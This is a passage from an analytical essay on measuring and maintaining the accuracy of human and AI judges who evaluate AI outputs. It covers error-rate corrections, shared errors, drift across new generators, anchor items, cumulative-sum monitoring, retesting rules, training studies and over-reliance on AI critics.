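Swofford and colleagues describe the same problem in forensic science, where a mediocre average can come from mediocre examiners or from a mixture of good and bad ones. If examiners often disagree about the same items, the group's error rate is a poor estimate of any one examiner's.

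Differences between judges also make the group's error rate less certain. Monson and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which each examiner has their own error rate, drawn from a common distribution. For false matches between bullets, the model gave a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.4%. A standard calculation that treats every comparison as equally likely to produce an error gives about 0.4% to 1.1%, which is too narrow.

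Models of this kind can also estimate each judge's own error rate by combining that judge's results with the group's. Khan and Carriquiry describe a palm-print examiner who made two false matches in 12 answers, an observed rate of 17%. Their simplest model estimated a much lower rate because few other examiners made any false matches. This keeps judges from being rated poorly over two unlucky items, but it also makes a bad judge look better until that judge has enough results to outweigh the group's.

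### Correcting a result for the judges' errors

If a program knows its judges' error rates, it can estimate the true share of flawed outputs from the share they flagged. The flags consist of flawed outputs that the judges caught and sound outputs that they wrongly flagged:

flagged share = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false-flag rate

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

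true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose judges flag 12% of a new system's outputs, with a catch rate of 85% and a false-flag rate of 10%. The true share of flawed outputs is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 2.7%. If the catch rate has fallen to 50% without anyone noticing, the true share is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 5%, almost twice the program's estimate.

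The false-flag rate matters even more when flaws are rare.

| False-flag rate | True share if catch rate is 85% | True share if catch rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 0% | 0% |

Few programs could measure a false-flag rate precisely enough to tell these rows apart. If judges wrongly flagged 10 of 100 sound test items, the 95% interval for their false-flag rate would be about 5% to 18%, which is consistent with every row in the table.

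*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and includes a rule for dividing test items between sound and flawed ones. In this example, the rule gives about six sound items for every flawed one. A program needs the opposite mix to detect a falling catch rate, because that rate is measured on flawed items. Even with 600 sound items and 100 flawed ones, the estimate of 2.7% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

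If the program could instead establish the right answers for 700 randomly chosen outputs of the new system, it could count the flaws directly, and the margin would be about 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. For all seven AI judges they examined, using the human votes directly was also more precise than using them to correct the AI's verdicts. The correction makes more sense when judges are very accurate, flaws are common or test items are much cheaper than new right answers.

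### When the correction breaks down

The correction works only if judges do better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines as having a catch rate higher than the false-flag rate. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are close, small errors in either can change the result greatly. The formula can also return a negative share, for example when judges with a supposed false-flag rate of 10% flag only 8% of the outputs. This may be chance, or the judges may have become less willing to flag anything.

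A judge's catch rate can be used to put an upper limit on the true failure rate even when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge with a low catch rate that reported no failures in a batch of conversations. The paper's conclusion, that such a result can't limit the true failure rate without independent human data, is slightly too strong. If tests had shown that the judge catches 20% of failures, and it had flagged none of 300 independent conversations, the rule of three would limit the flagged share to 1% and the true share to about 5%. But the paper's catch rate of roughly 20% couldn't be used this way, because it counted kinds of failure rather than individual failures.

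The most serious problem for a program that evaluates new systems is that judges' error rates may change from one generator to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates change when a newer generator has subtler flaws.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma than when grading Qwen. The table shows several estimates of Gemma's lead based on that judge's verdicts.

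| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' results with the same error rates produced a worse estimate than the raw result, and it still pointed in the wrong direction with false confidence. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

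Prediction-powered inference estimates each model's accuracy from a sample of answers whose truth is known, and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine the estimate. It gives the verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. It was the only method that identified the better model, though it greatly exaggerated that model's lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between catch rate and false-flag rate for each model before reusing error rates. This check would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics, the two models' gaps were not clearly different, but applying the same correction to both still led to the conclusion that Qwen was better when they were almost equal.

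These judges were AIs, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. But the same algebra applies to human judges, and the study of AI-written articles shows that a person's catch rate can also fall sharply with a single new model. A program should therefore test its judges on each new generator's output before correcting that generator's score.

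### Estimating errors without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its example was patient records, in which several people may record different answers to the same question.

The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdict on each item. It calculates how often each judge disagrees with them, then calculates new probabilities for the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

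A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose judges A, B and C each review equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and each is as likely to err on one kind as on the other. A and B agree on 81.5% of items, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 67.5%. If their errors are independent, doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. For A, 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 is 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, and this corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 85% for B and 75% for C. (It assumes that the judges are right more often than not, because three judges who were wrong equally often would produce the same agreement.)

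The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model, which it describes as simplified but very useful.

Now suppose that A and B always give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, while C is right 95% of the time and errs independently. C then agrees with each of them on 77% of items. The calculation rates A and B as perfect and C, the most accurate judge, as 77% accurate, because it counts every disagreement with A and B as C's error, even when C is right.

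Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them against. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why tests share errors: they may measure the same thing, or they may all be worse at detecting mild disease. Similarly, judges may share errors because they learned the same cues or because they all struggle with subtle flaws.

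Shared errors can be far more common than they would be if judges erred independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were right 91% to 93% of the time, and these judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

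Dawid and Skene's approach can still be better than the alternatives when there is no answer key. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming that tests err independently biased the estimates, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. More elaborate models allow for some shared errors, but researchers then need to know which judges are likely to share them. A small set of items with known answers can show this, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using one to identify shared mistakes before trusting a consensus.

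Test items with known answers are even more important for detecting a decline in judges' accuracy. Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each judge behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. Fitting the model separately to each month's verdicts might reveal one judge drifting away from the others. But if a new generator removes a cue that all the judges rely on, they may keep agreeing with one another, and the model will still rate them as accurate.

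## How long does a passed test stay valid?

A passed test shows that a judge could accurately grade items like those on the test. The result stays valid as long as the items remain similar and the judge hasn't changed. It can become invalid as soon as a new generator changes the items, but it may still be valid after a year of grading the same generator's output.

Professions usually retest people at fixed intervals. Australian fingerprint examiners train for five years, take a final test lasting several days, and then apply for recertification every five years, according to *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*. A test for judges of AI output can go out of date much sooner, or can fail to cover the job from the start. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two raters with over 15 years' experience scored English–Chinese interpreting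 by people and machines. They first rated five samples separately and agreed closely, but all five came from human interpreters, so their agreement gave little evidence of how consistently they would rate a machine.

Automated detectors provide a clean test of the principle, because a fixed program can't forget or get tired. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained a program to spot fake videos of people talking to a webcam. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in the collection it had learned from, but only 64.2% of those in a later version made with newer tools. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the real videos in the first collection and 4.2% in the second, so its d′ halved, from about 4.2 to 2.1. The program was the same both times, so the whole decline came from the change in the videos. (The second collection also showed different people and included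 a new type of fake.)

A detector trained on the newer videos caught 97.8% of the older fakes but wrongly flagged 24% of the older real videos. Passing a test on the newest generator therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on earlier ones.

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on fakes in roughly the order in which they had appeared since 2018. The detectors did little better than chance on collections released after their training. People may adapt better, since four of Russell and colleagues' five experts stayed accurate when a new model arrived. Once a new generator appears, an old pass no longer shows whether a judge is accurate, though the judge may be as accurate as before.

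### Bigger databases, harder comparisons

Fingerprint examiners have faced a similar change. A database search can turn up a close non-match, a print from the wrong person that looks unusually like the right one, as happened in the Mayfield case. Larger databases are more likely to contain close non-matches, so an error rate measured with a small database may be too low for a large one.

*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) measured how often examiners are misled by similar prints from different fingers. Examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took a compulsory online test that included two such close non-matches. The prints agreed at eight points but differed at another. Each agency had five days to answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", though the instructions discouraged "inconclusive", as Chinese casework does.

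Examiners gave false matches in 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) on one pair of prints and in 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the other. Many who made these errors hadn't noted any important difference between the prints, while others had noticed differences but explained them away.

The first pair was clearly difficult, and had already misled examiners elsewhere. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11 of 124 examiners in one earlier study and 3 of 29 in another had wrongly matched it. The Chinese error rate was higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

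But two pairs can't show how often examiners meet such prints in real cases. American researchers came closer to answering that when they repeated the FBI's first large study of fingerprint examiners. The draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study* explain that the FBI's database had grown from about 58 million people's prints in 2009, when researchers chose the first study's non-matching pairs, to about 128 million in 2021, when they chose new ones. The search software had also improved, so its wrong candidates were likely to look more like the right print.

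*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports that the 156 examiners made false matches on 0.2% of the non-matching pairs they saw, and that one examiner made most of those errors. The first study's rate was 0.1%, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The researchers found no evidence of an increase, and suggest that some agencies' precautions against close non-matches may be working.

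The two findings are compatible. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 answers on 151 non-matching pairs, or about 75 per pair. If one of those pairs had been as misleading as Koehler and Liu's first pair, about 12 examiners would have wrongly called it a match, but no two examiners made the same false match. If these 151 pairs were typical, then by the rule of three, no more than about 2% of such pairs are likely to be that misleading. The American examiners could also avoid a decision more easily, and judged 30% of the non-matching pairs inconclusive or unsuitable.

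The new study was worth doing even though it found no clear rise, because until then nobody knew whether the old error rate still applied. But its results were published in April 2025, more than 15 years after the first pairs were selected, and an AI evaluation program needs an answer within weeks.

### When the scale moves

A judge's ratings can also drift, because people rate each item partly by comparison with the others they see. Researchers have measured this most carefully with synthetic speech, which listeners rate from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The average rating is called the mean opinion score.

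In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate speech systems from a 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an account of the team's later work, describes four more experiments in which scores depended on whether better and worse systems were present.

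Rankings seem to last longer than scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, combined recordings from 187 sources, including some human speakers, in one test with 304 listeners. Within each past contest, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher. But the scores typically differed from the originals, by as much as 0.77 points in one contest.

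The same researchers then narrowed the range of quality by repeatedly discarding the lower-rated half of the systems and having new listeners rate the rest (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*). In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. The score of one system, the best of its year in the original test, fell by 1.28 points, from about 4.1 to 2.8.

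The narrower range probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The original listeners were Japanese speakers, whereas the new ones were native English speakers. Some of the top systems may also have ranked high because of lucky ratings, which were unlikely to recur. The new listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they were still judging absolute quality to some extent.

The narrower range also let listeners reliably tell apart 25 pairs among the top 11 systems, up from 2. An evaluation program therefore has to choose between keeping old systems in the test, which keeps the scale stable, and dropping them, which makes the best systems easier to tell apart.

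Drift like this can make progress look like decline. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but better competing systems may partly explain the drop. Similarly, if an AI developer releases a model only when judges rate it at least 4 out of 5, that standard may get harder to meet every year. Verdicts on plain errors should drift less, because a wrong drug dose is wrong whatever else the judge has read. But judges could still change how bad a flaw must be before they flag it.

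*Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates each rater's harshness by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same recordings. Repeating this estimate over time would show whether one judge was becoming stricter than the rest, but not whether all the judges were drifting together.

### Anchor items and equating

A program can detect shared drift by including the same outputs, called anchor items, in every round of testing. Because these outputs stay the same, any change in their ratings comes from the judges.

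*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, would include five to ten translations of known quality in each session and filter out raters who misjudge them. That is enough to detect a rater who isn't trying, but not one whose accuracy has declined moderately. With five bad translations, a rater who catches 90% of flaws would catch all five 59% of the time, and one who catches 75% would do so 24% of the time. To detect a moderate decline, the program would need to combine results from many sessions.

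Judges shouldn't know which items are anchors. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality, one group of listeners who had heard about "anchors" during training rated the same muffled recordings much lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. Judges may also remember anchors from earlier rounds, so a program should replace a few in each round.

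Anchors don't fully stabilize a scale either. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores changed with the mix of other recordings even though the anchors stayed the same. In *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), listeners rated one audio system at a time with a deliberately poor recording as an anchor. On a 100-point scale, most scores were within 1.4 points of those from a test that presented the systems together, but one system scored noticeably lower.

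Another approach is to compare every new system with the same set of old ones. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, uses an AI judge to compare each new system's translations of 70 texts with those of 20 fixed systems. Adding other systems therefore doesn't change a system's score. But each new system requires 1,400 comparisons, which would take a person about 23 hours at one minute each. The comparisons will also become less useful once new systems beat all 20 old ones.

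Anchors can show how new generators affect judges only if each round also includes fresh items from the newest generator. Suppose the same judges catch 85% of the flaws in the anchors and 80% of those in the fresh items in March, then 85% and 60% in June. Their score on the anchors didn't change, so June's fresh items were probably about 20 points harder. If that score had fallen to 70%, about 15 points of the 20-point drop on fresh items would probably reflect a change in the judges.

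Test designers use shared items in this way to adjust scores for differences in difficulty, which is called equating. Scurich and Albright argue that different versions of a proficiency test must be equally clear and difficult, partly out of fairness, and equating helps when they aren't. In the first version of the example, it would add about 20 points to June's results on the fresh items, so that judges tested in June don't look worse than those tested in March.

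The program shouldn't use the adjusted figure to correct the new generator's score, though. The judges missed 40% of the flaws in its output, so the correction should use their actual catch rate of 60%.

### A chart that signals a drop

Waiting for a full set of new test results can delay finding a problem. A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, updates after every test item and signals when mistakes come too close together.

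Suppose a judge normally catches 90% of flaws, and the program wants to detect a drop to 75%. After such a drop, a miss would be 2.5 times as likely (25% instead of 10%), while a catch would be only slightly less likely (75% instead of 90%). On a logarithmic scale, one miss is about as much evidence of a decline as five catches are against it. So each miss adds 5 points to the judge's score and each catch subtracts 1. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise credit from a good year could hide a bad month.

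Say the program sounds an alarm at 15 points. The judge catches 18 of the first 20 planted flaws, missing the 7th and the 18th, and has 3 points when a new generator arrives. The next ten flaws come from that generator:

| Flaw | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
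| Score | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 17 |

The alarm sounds at the 30th flaw. Four misses in ten could still be bad luck, so the judge should take a longer test before anyone draws conclusions.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real decline. The averages below assume the judge starts with zero points.

| Alarm threshold | Flaws per false alarm, if the judge still catches 90% | Flaws until the alarm, after a fall to 75% |
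|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 250 | about 23 |
| 20 points | about 690 | about 33 |

If 20 judges each see ten planted flaws a month, the lower threshold gives a false alarm about every five weeks, and the higher one about every three and a half months. The chart is quicker than a before-and-after comparison with 80 flawed items in each period, partly because it assumes the 90% figure is already known. If that figure is wrong, the alarm rates will be wrong too.

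The chart above covers only missed flaws, so the program needs a second chart for sound outputs that the judge wrongly flags. It should also chart anchors and fresh items separately. An alarm on the fresh items alone suggests the new generator is harder to judge, while an alarm on the anchors suggests the judge has changed.

### A retesting rule

A program could combine these tools by testing each judge on ten flawed and ten sound outputs from any generator that is new to its judges, before it publishes scores for that generator. A judge who catches six or fewer of the flawed outputs, or wrongly flags three or more of the sound ones, would take a longer test before continuing.

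This short test reliably detects only large declines. A judge who catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs has about a 2% chance of failing, so with 20 judges, someone would fail by chance about every second round. A judge whose catch rate has fallen to 75% has only about a 22% chance of catching six or fewer flaws. Pooling the results can reveal a moderate decline across the group, and the charts can reveal moderate declines in individuals later.

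Had the rule been applied in Russell and colleagues' study, Expert 3, who caught only 17% of o1-Pro's articles, would almost certainly have failed. Expert 2 would have had about a two in three chance of failing on Claude's articles, mostly for flagging human-written articles as AI-written. A yearly test could have missed both problems for months. This example makes the rule look better than it should, though, because the experts were identifying AI-written articles, not looking for flaws.

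The rule would apply often. Hack and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and other researchers were using OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 before the end of the year. If a program follows three companies and each releases a new model every three months, its judges will take 12 short tests a year, each with 240 items.

| Time per item | 12 short tests (20 items each) | 12 full tests (160 items each) |
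|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 working weeks | 48 working weeks |

A full test here has 80 flawed and 80 sound items. For short answers, the short tests are practical and even the full ones are possible. For work as slow to judge as the professional projects in Patwardhan and colleagues' study, full tests would leave a judge almost no time for anything else.

The program should retest judges even when no new model has been released, because judges can become less willing to flag anything when flaws become rare, and a developer can update a model without changing its name. A yearly test and the running charts would give some protection against both. The program should also retest judges when the kind of request changes, for example from general medical questions to drug doses.

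### Scarce experts and scarce items

So much testing could waste the time of experts who are already hard to find, and use up good test items as fast as anyone can make them. Good items can also be expensive, as forensic science shows. Eldridge and colleagues explain that examiners rarely see close non-matches in training or proficiency tests, partly because these take so long to find. The team spent almost four years building a shared library of them with a US government award of $616,407. Volunteers left marks under observation, so there was no doubt whose they were, and police laboratories searched their databases for lookalikes. The library holds about 5,500 marks from 100 people, at an average cost of about $112 per mark.

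Some of that work can be reused. Each mark comes with low-, medium- and high-quality prints from the same person, so trainers can make a comparison easier or harder without starting again, and many laboratories can use the same collection. AI evaluators could share items too, but theirs become outdated faster. Flawed answers from last year's model can still serve as anchors or as practice for new judges, but they can't show whether anyone can judge this year's model.

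Generating new outputs takes almost no effort, but establishing which ones are flawed takes a lot. If all the judges in a program take the same short test, it needs 20 new items for each generator, or 240 a year. If each of 20 judges gets different items, it needs 4,800 a year. Shared items are the only realistic choice for difficult work, although they make the pooled result less precise and let judges compare notes.

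The objection is strongest where each item takes hours to judge and only a few people can judge it. A program in that position could save its tests for generators whose scores will affect an important decision, such as whether to release a medical model. It could also publish each score with the name of the last generator on which it tested its judges. Readers would then know when a score relies on judges who passed their test on a different generator.

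## Can training, discussion or AI assistance keep judges accurate?

If retesting shows that a judge has become less accurate, the program could train the judge, have several judges check the same output, give the judge an AI assistant, or have a machine do the judging instead.

### Lessons about a new generator

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short lesson helps people recognize AI-generated faces. Each of the 524 participants judged faces from one of five generators. Three of these, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, are older programs that specialize in faces. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and GPT-5's image generator, make pictures of anything a user describes.

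To write the lessons, the researchers examined 100 images from each of the five generators and listed the visible faults, such as mismatched earrings or unnaturally smooth skin. About half the participants took a general lesson, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five. The others took a specific lesson, with a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions, about the one generator whose faces they would judge. Everyone took a test before the lesson and another, with new images, after it. In each test, they judged ten single faces as real or fake and picked the real face out of ten pairs.

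The table shows how often people judged single faces correctly.

| Generator | General lesson, before → after | Specific lesson, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| SD3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

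Faces from the newest generators weren't the hardest to spot. SD3.5 and GPT-5 often made people look too perfect, which untrained participants noticed, while the older generators' faults were in small details. A generator's release date therefore doesn't show how much help judges will need.

The specific lesson helped more than the general one with the two newest generators, but the difference was not statistically significant for the three older ones. On SD3.5's faces, the general lesson lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, mainly because people began to call more real photographs fake. They still seemed able to tell real faces from fake ones, since they did as well as before on the pairs (92.7% before the lesson, 93.2% after), where one face was always fake and being more suspicious couldn't lower their accuracy. Every participant took one of the lessons, so practice may account for some of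 the gains.

The list of faults shows how quickly a lesson can go out of date. The left and right earrings didn't match in more than half of the images with earrings from the three older generators, but the researchers found no mismatches in GPT-5's images. Checking earrings would have been an excellent cue for someone who learned it in 2023, but useless against GPT-5.

Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without another lesson. Average accuracy had changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 points, depending on the group and the task, and none of the declines was statistically significant. Results were similar on 20 new faces from the same generator. This is good evidence that people remembered what they had learned, but Guo and colleagues retested everyone on the generator they had already studied, so it doesn't show that the training would work on a new one. Each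 combination of generator and lesson also had only about 34 people, so the test could have missed a decline of several points.

### Choosing people and showing examples

Choosing the right people can matter as much as training them. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, alongside ordinary participants. All the fake faces came from StyleGAN3. Some participants first had a five-minute lesson that pointed out typical faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on practice faces. The table shows the participants' average d′.

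| | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |

The negative value means that untrained people called the real faces fake more often than they did the AI faces. The lesson only brought ordinary participants up to the level of guessing, which untrained super-recognizers had already reached. It helped both groups by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognizers rely on something other than the faults in the lesson. (Different people took the test with and without the lesson, and nobody was retested later.)

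Untrained participants in Guo and colleagues' study were right about 65% of the time on faces from the same generator, StyleGAN3. The choice of images may explain much of the gap between this result and Gray and colleagues' result, because Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats or glasses, where StyleGAN3 often makes mistakes. They also allowed only ten seconds per face. Even with one generator, a judge's score can depend heavily on which outputs the testers pick.

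Both studies took their real photographs from a collection that was also used to train StyleGAN3. Its fakes may therefore resemble those photographs unusually closely, which could be another reason Guo and colleagues' participants found some older fakes harder to identify than newer ones.

A couple of examples are sometimes enough to keep judges accurate. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to judge 120 pictures each, half of them AI-generated. The researchers sent some of the pictures repeatedly through social networks, which blurs details, and printed and scanned or rephotographed others. The fake pictures of events such as wars and disasters came from the image generators SD3.5 and Flux.1. The fake everyday scenes came from those two as well as DALL-E 3, Midjourney and several older generators.

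After seeing two more pictures as examples, participants took a second test. They caught 55.9% of the AI images, up from 42.1%, and wrongly flagged 18.1% of the real ones, down from 22.5%. Their d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. In the everyday scenes, they caught about as many undamaged AI images as before (66.4%, compared with 64.9%), but they caught 66.3% of those sent through social networks, up from 46.9%. People seem to have learned mainly to recognize AI images despite the damage. Li and colleagues describe no comparison group that took both tests without seeing the examples, so practice may again explain part of the gain.

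These studies all tested whether people could recognize AI images, not whether they could find mistakes in AI work. The closest evidence on judging quality comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that programmers fixed more hidden defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed.

Guo and colleagues' method should still be useful for text. A program could collect about 100 outputs from a new generator, have specialists list the flaws, and build a short lesson around the common ones. The practice questions should include plenty of sound outputs, so that judges don't just become more suspicious. None of the three studies trained people on one generator and tested them on its successor, so a program should plan to write a new lesson for each new generator.

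### Two judges and discussion

Two judges who work separately can each catch flaws that the other misses. Suppose each catches 80% of flaws and misses the rest at random. If a specialist reviews everything that either judge flags, 96% of the flaws reach the specialist. The specialist also has to do more needless reviews. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, also at random, the specialist receives 19% of them.

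A second judge helps much less if both have the same blind spot. Suppose 15% of flaws are of a kind neither judge recognizes, and each judge catches 94% of the rest. Each still catches 80% of all flaws, but together they catch only 85%, and adding more judges with the same blind spot could not raise that further. Yet they would appear more reliable than judges who miss flaws independently, because they would give the same verdict on about 90% of flawed outputs instead of 68%.

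The 12 experts in *EduPanel* shared a blind spot of this kind and all accepted a wrong explanation of cell division. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which combining people's answers about AI-generated faces improved accuracy and another in which it gave no advantage. If most people find AI faces more convincing than real ones, as the untrained participants in Gray and colleagues' own study did, a majority vote will repeat their mistake.

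Discussion can fix simple misunderstandings. In TASTE, the test of judgment about AI safety research, about a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings or unfamiliarity with earlier work. Baig and colleagues considered discussion one of two design choices important for high agreement, though agreement rose only for preferences in which the researchers were strongly confident. A reader commenting on Baig and colleagues' post estimated that each proposal got only about ten minutes of reading and discussion, so longer conversations might have achieved more.

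Judges can also teach each other cues. In Russell and colleagues' study, discussion might have spread Expert 1's trick of looking for overused names, though the researchers didn't test this. It could also have spread Expert 3's misplaced trust in contractions, particularly if Expert 3 had been senior to the others.

For that reason, judges should record their verdicts before they talk, and the program should use those first verdicts to measure each judge's accuracy. It should also choose some unanimous verdicts for discussion, because judges who discuss only their disagreements will never discuss a flaw that all of them missed. Even then, they may need someone with different knowledge to notice the flaw, such as a biologist for the video about cell division.

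### AI critics and over-reliance

An AI critic may catch flaws that a panel of people has missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a language model to critique code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting its false alarms.

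Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about texts they couldn't see. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help. Part of that gain probably came from learning what the text said, so a judge who can already read the whole output might gain less.

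Today's models are far stronger critics, but they can still wrongly reassure a judge. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave several AI systems four published economics papers with errors that he had helped identify or correct. One was a 1985 paper by a future Nobel laureate, whose error had gone unnoticed for about 40 years. Every system at first called the disputed result correct, or essentially correct.

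Toda then questioned the faulty step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quickly agreed that it wasn't justified, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. The system was very useful to Toda, who already suspected where the problem was, but a reviewer who had asked only whether the proof was right would have become more confident in a false result.

By Toda's own account, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error in another paper at the first prompt and correctly proved the original claim. This contradicts his conclusion that none of the systems found a true error without substantial guidance. The correction, published in 2023, may have been in the model's training data, but OSVerify's work on OpenAI's preprints shows that AI systems can now find serious errors. Toda's trials were one expert's conversations, not an experiment, so they don't show how many more errors a typical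 judge would catch with an AI critic.

How much a critic helps depends on what the judge does with its claims. For example, a judge working alone might catch 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. A critic might identify 75% of the flaws but also report a flaw in 20% of the sound outputs. A judge who checks the critic's claims might accept 90% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. In the table, the judge's mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to the critic's.

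| How the judge works | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Reads everything and accepts every claim | 90% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Reads everything and checks every claim | 87% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Checks the claims but reads nothing else | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |

Accepting every claim raises the catch rate to 90%, but d′ hardly changes, so the judge has mostly just become more willing to flag. If an experiment reported only catch rates, this judge would look like the best of the four.

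The judge in the last row over-relies on the critic in a less obvious way. This judge rejects most of the critic's false claims and does better than someone working alone, but misses every flaw that the critic misses. If a new generator's flaws are also harder for the critic to detect, the judge's catch rate will fall with the critic's. The risk is greater if the critic and the generator are closely related, because they may make the same mistakes.

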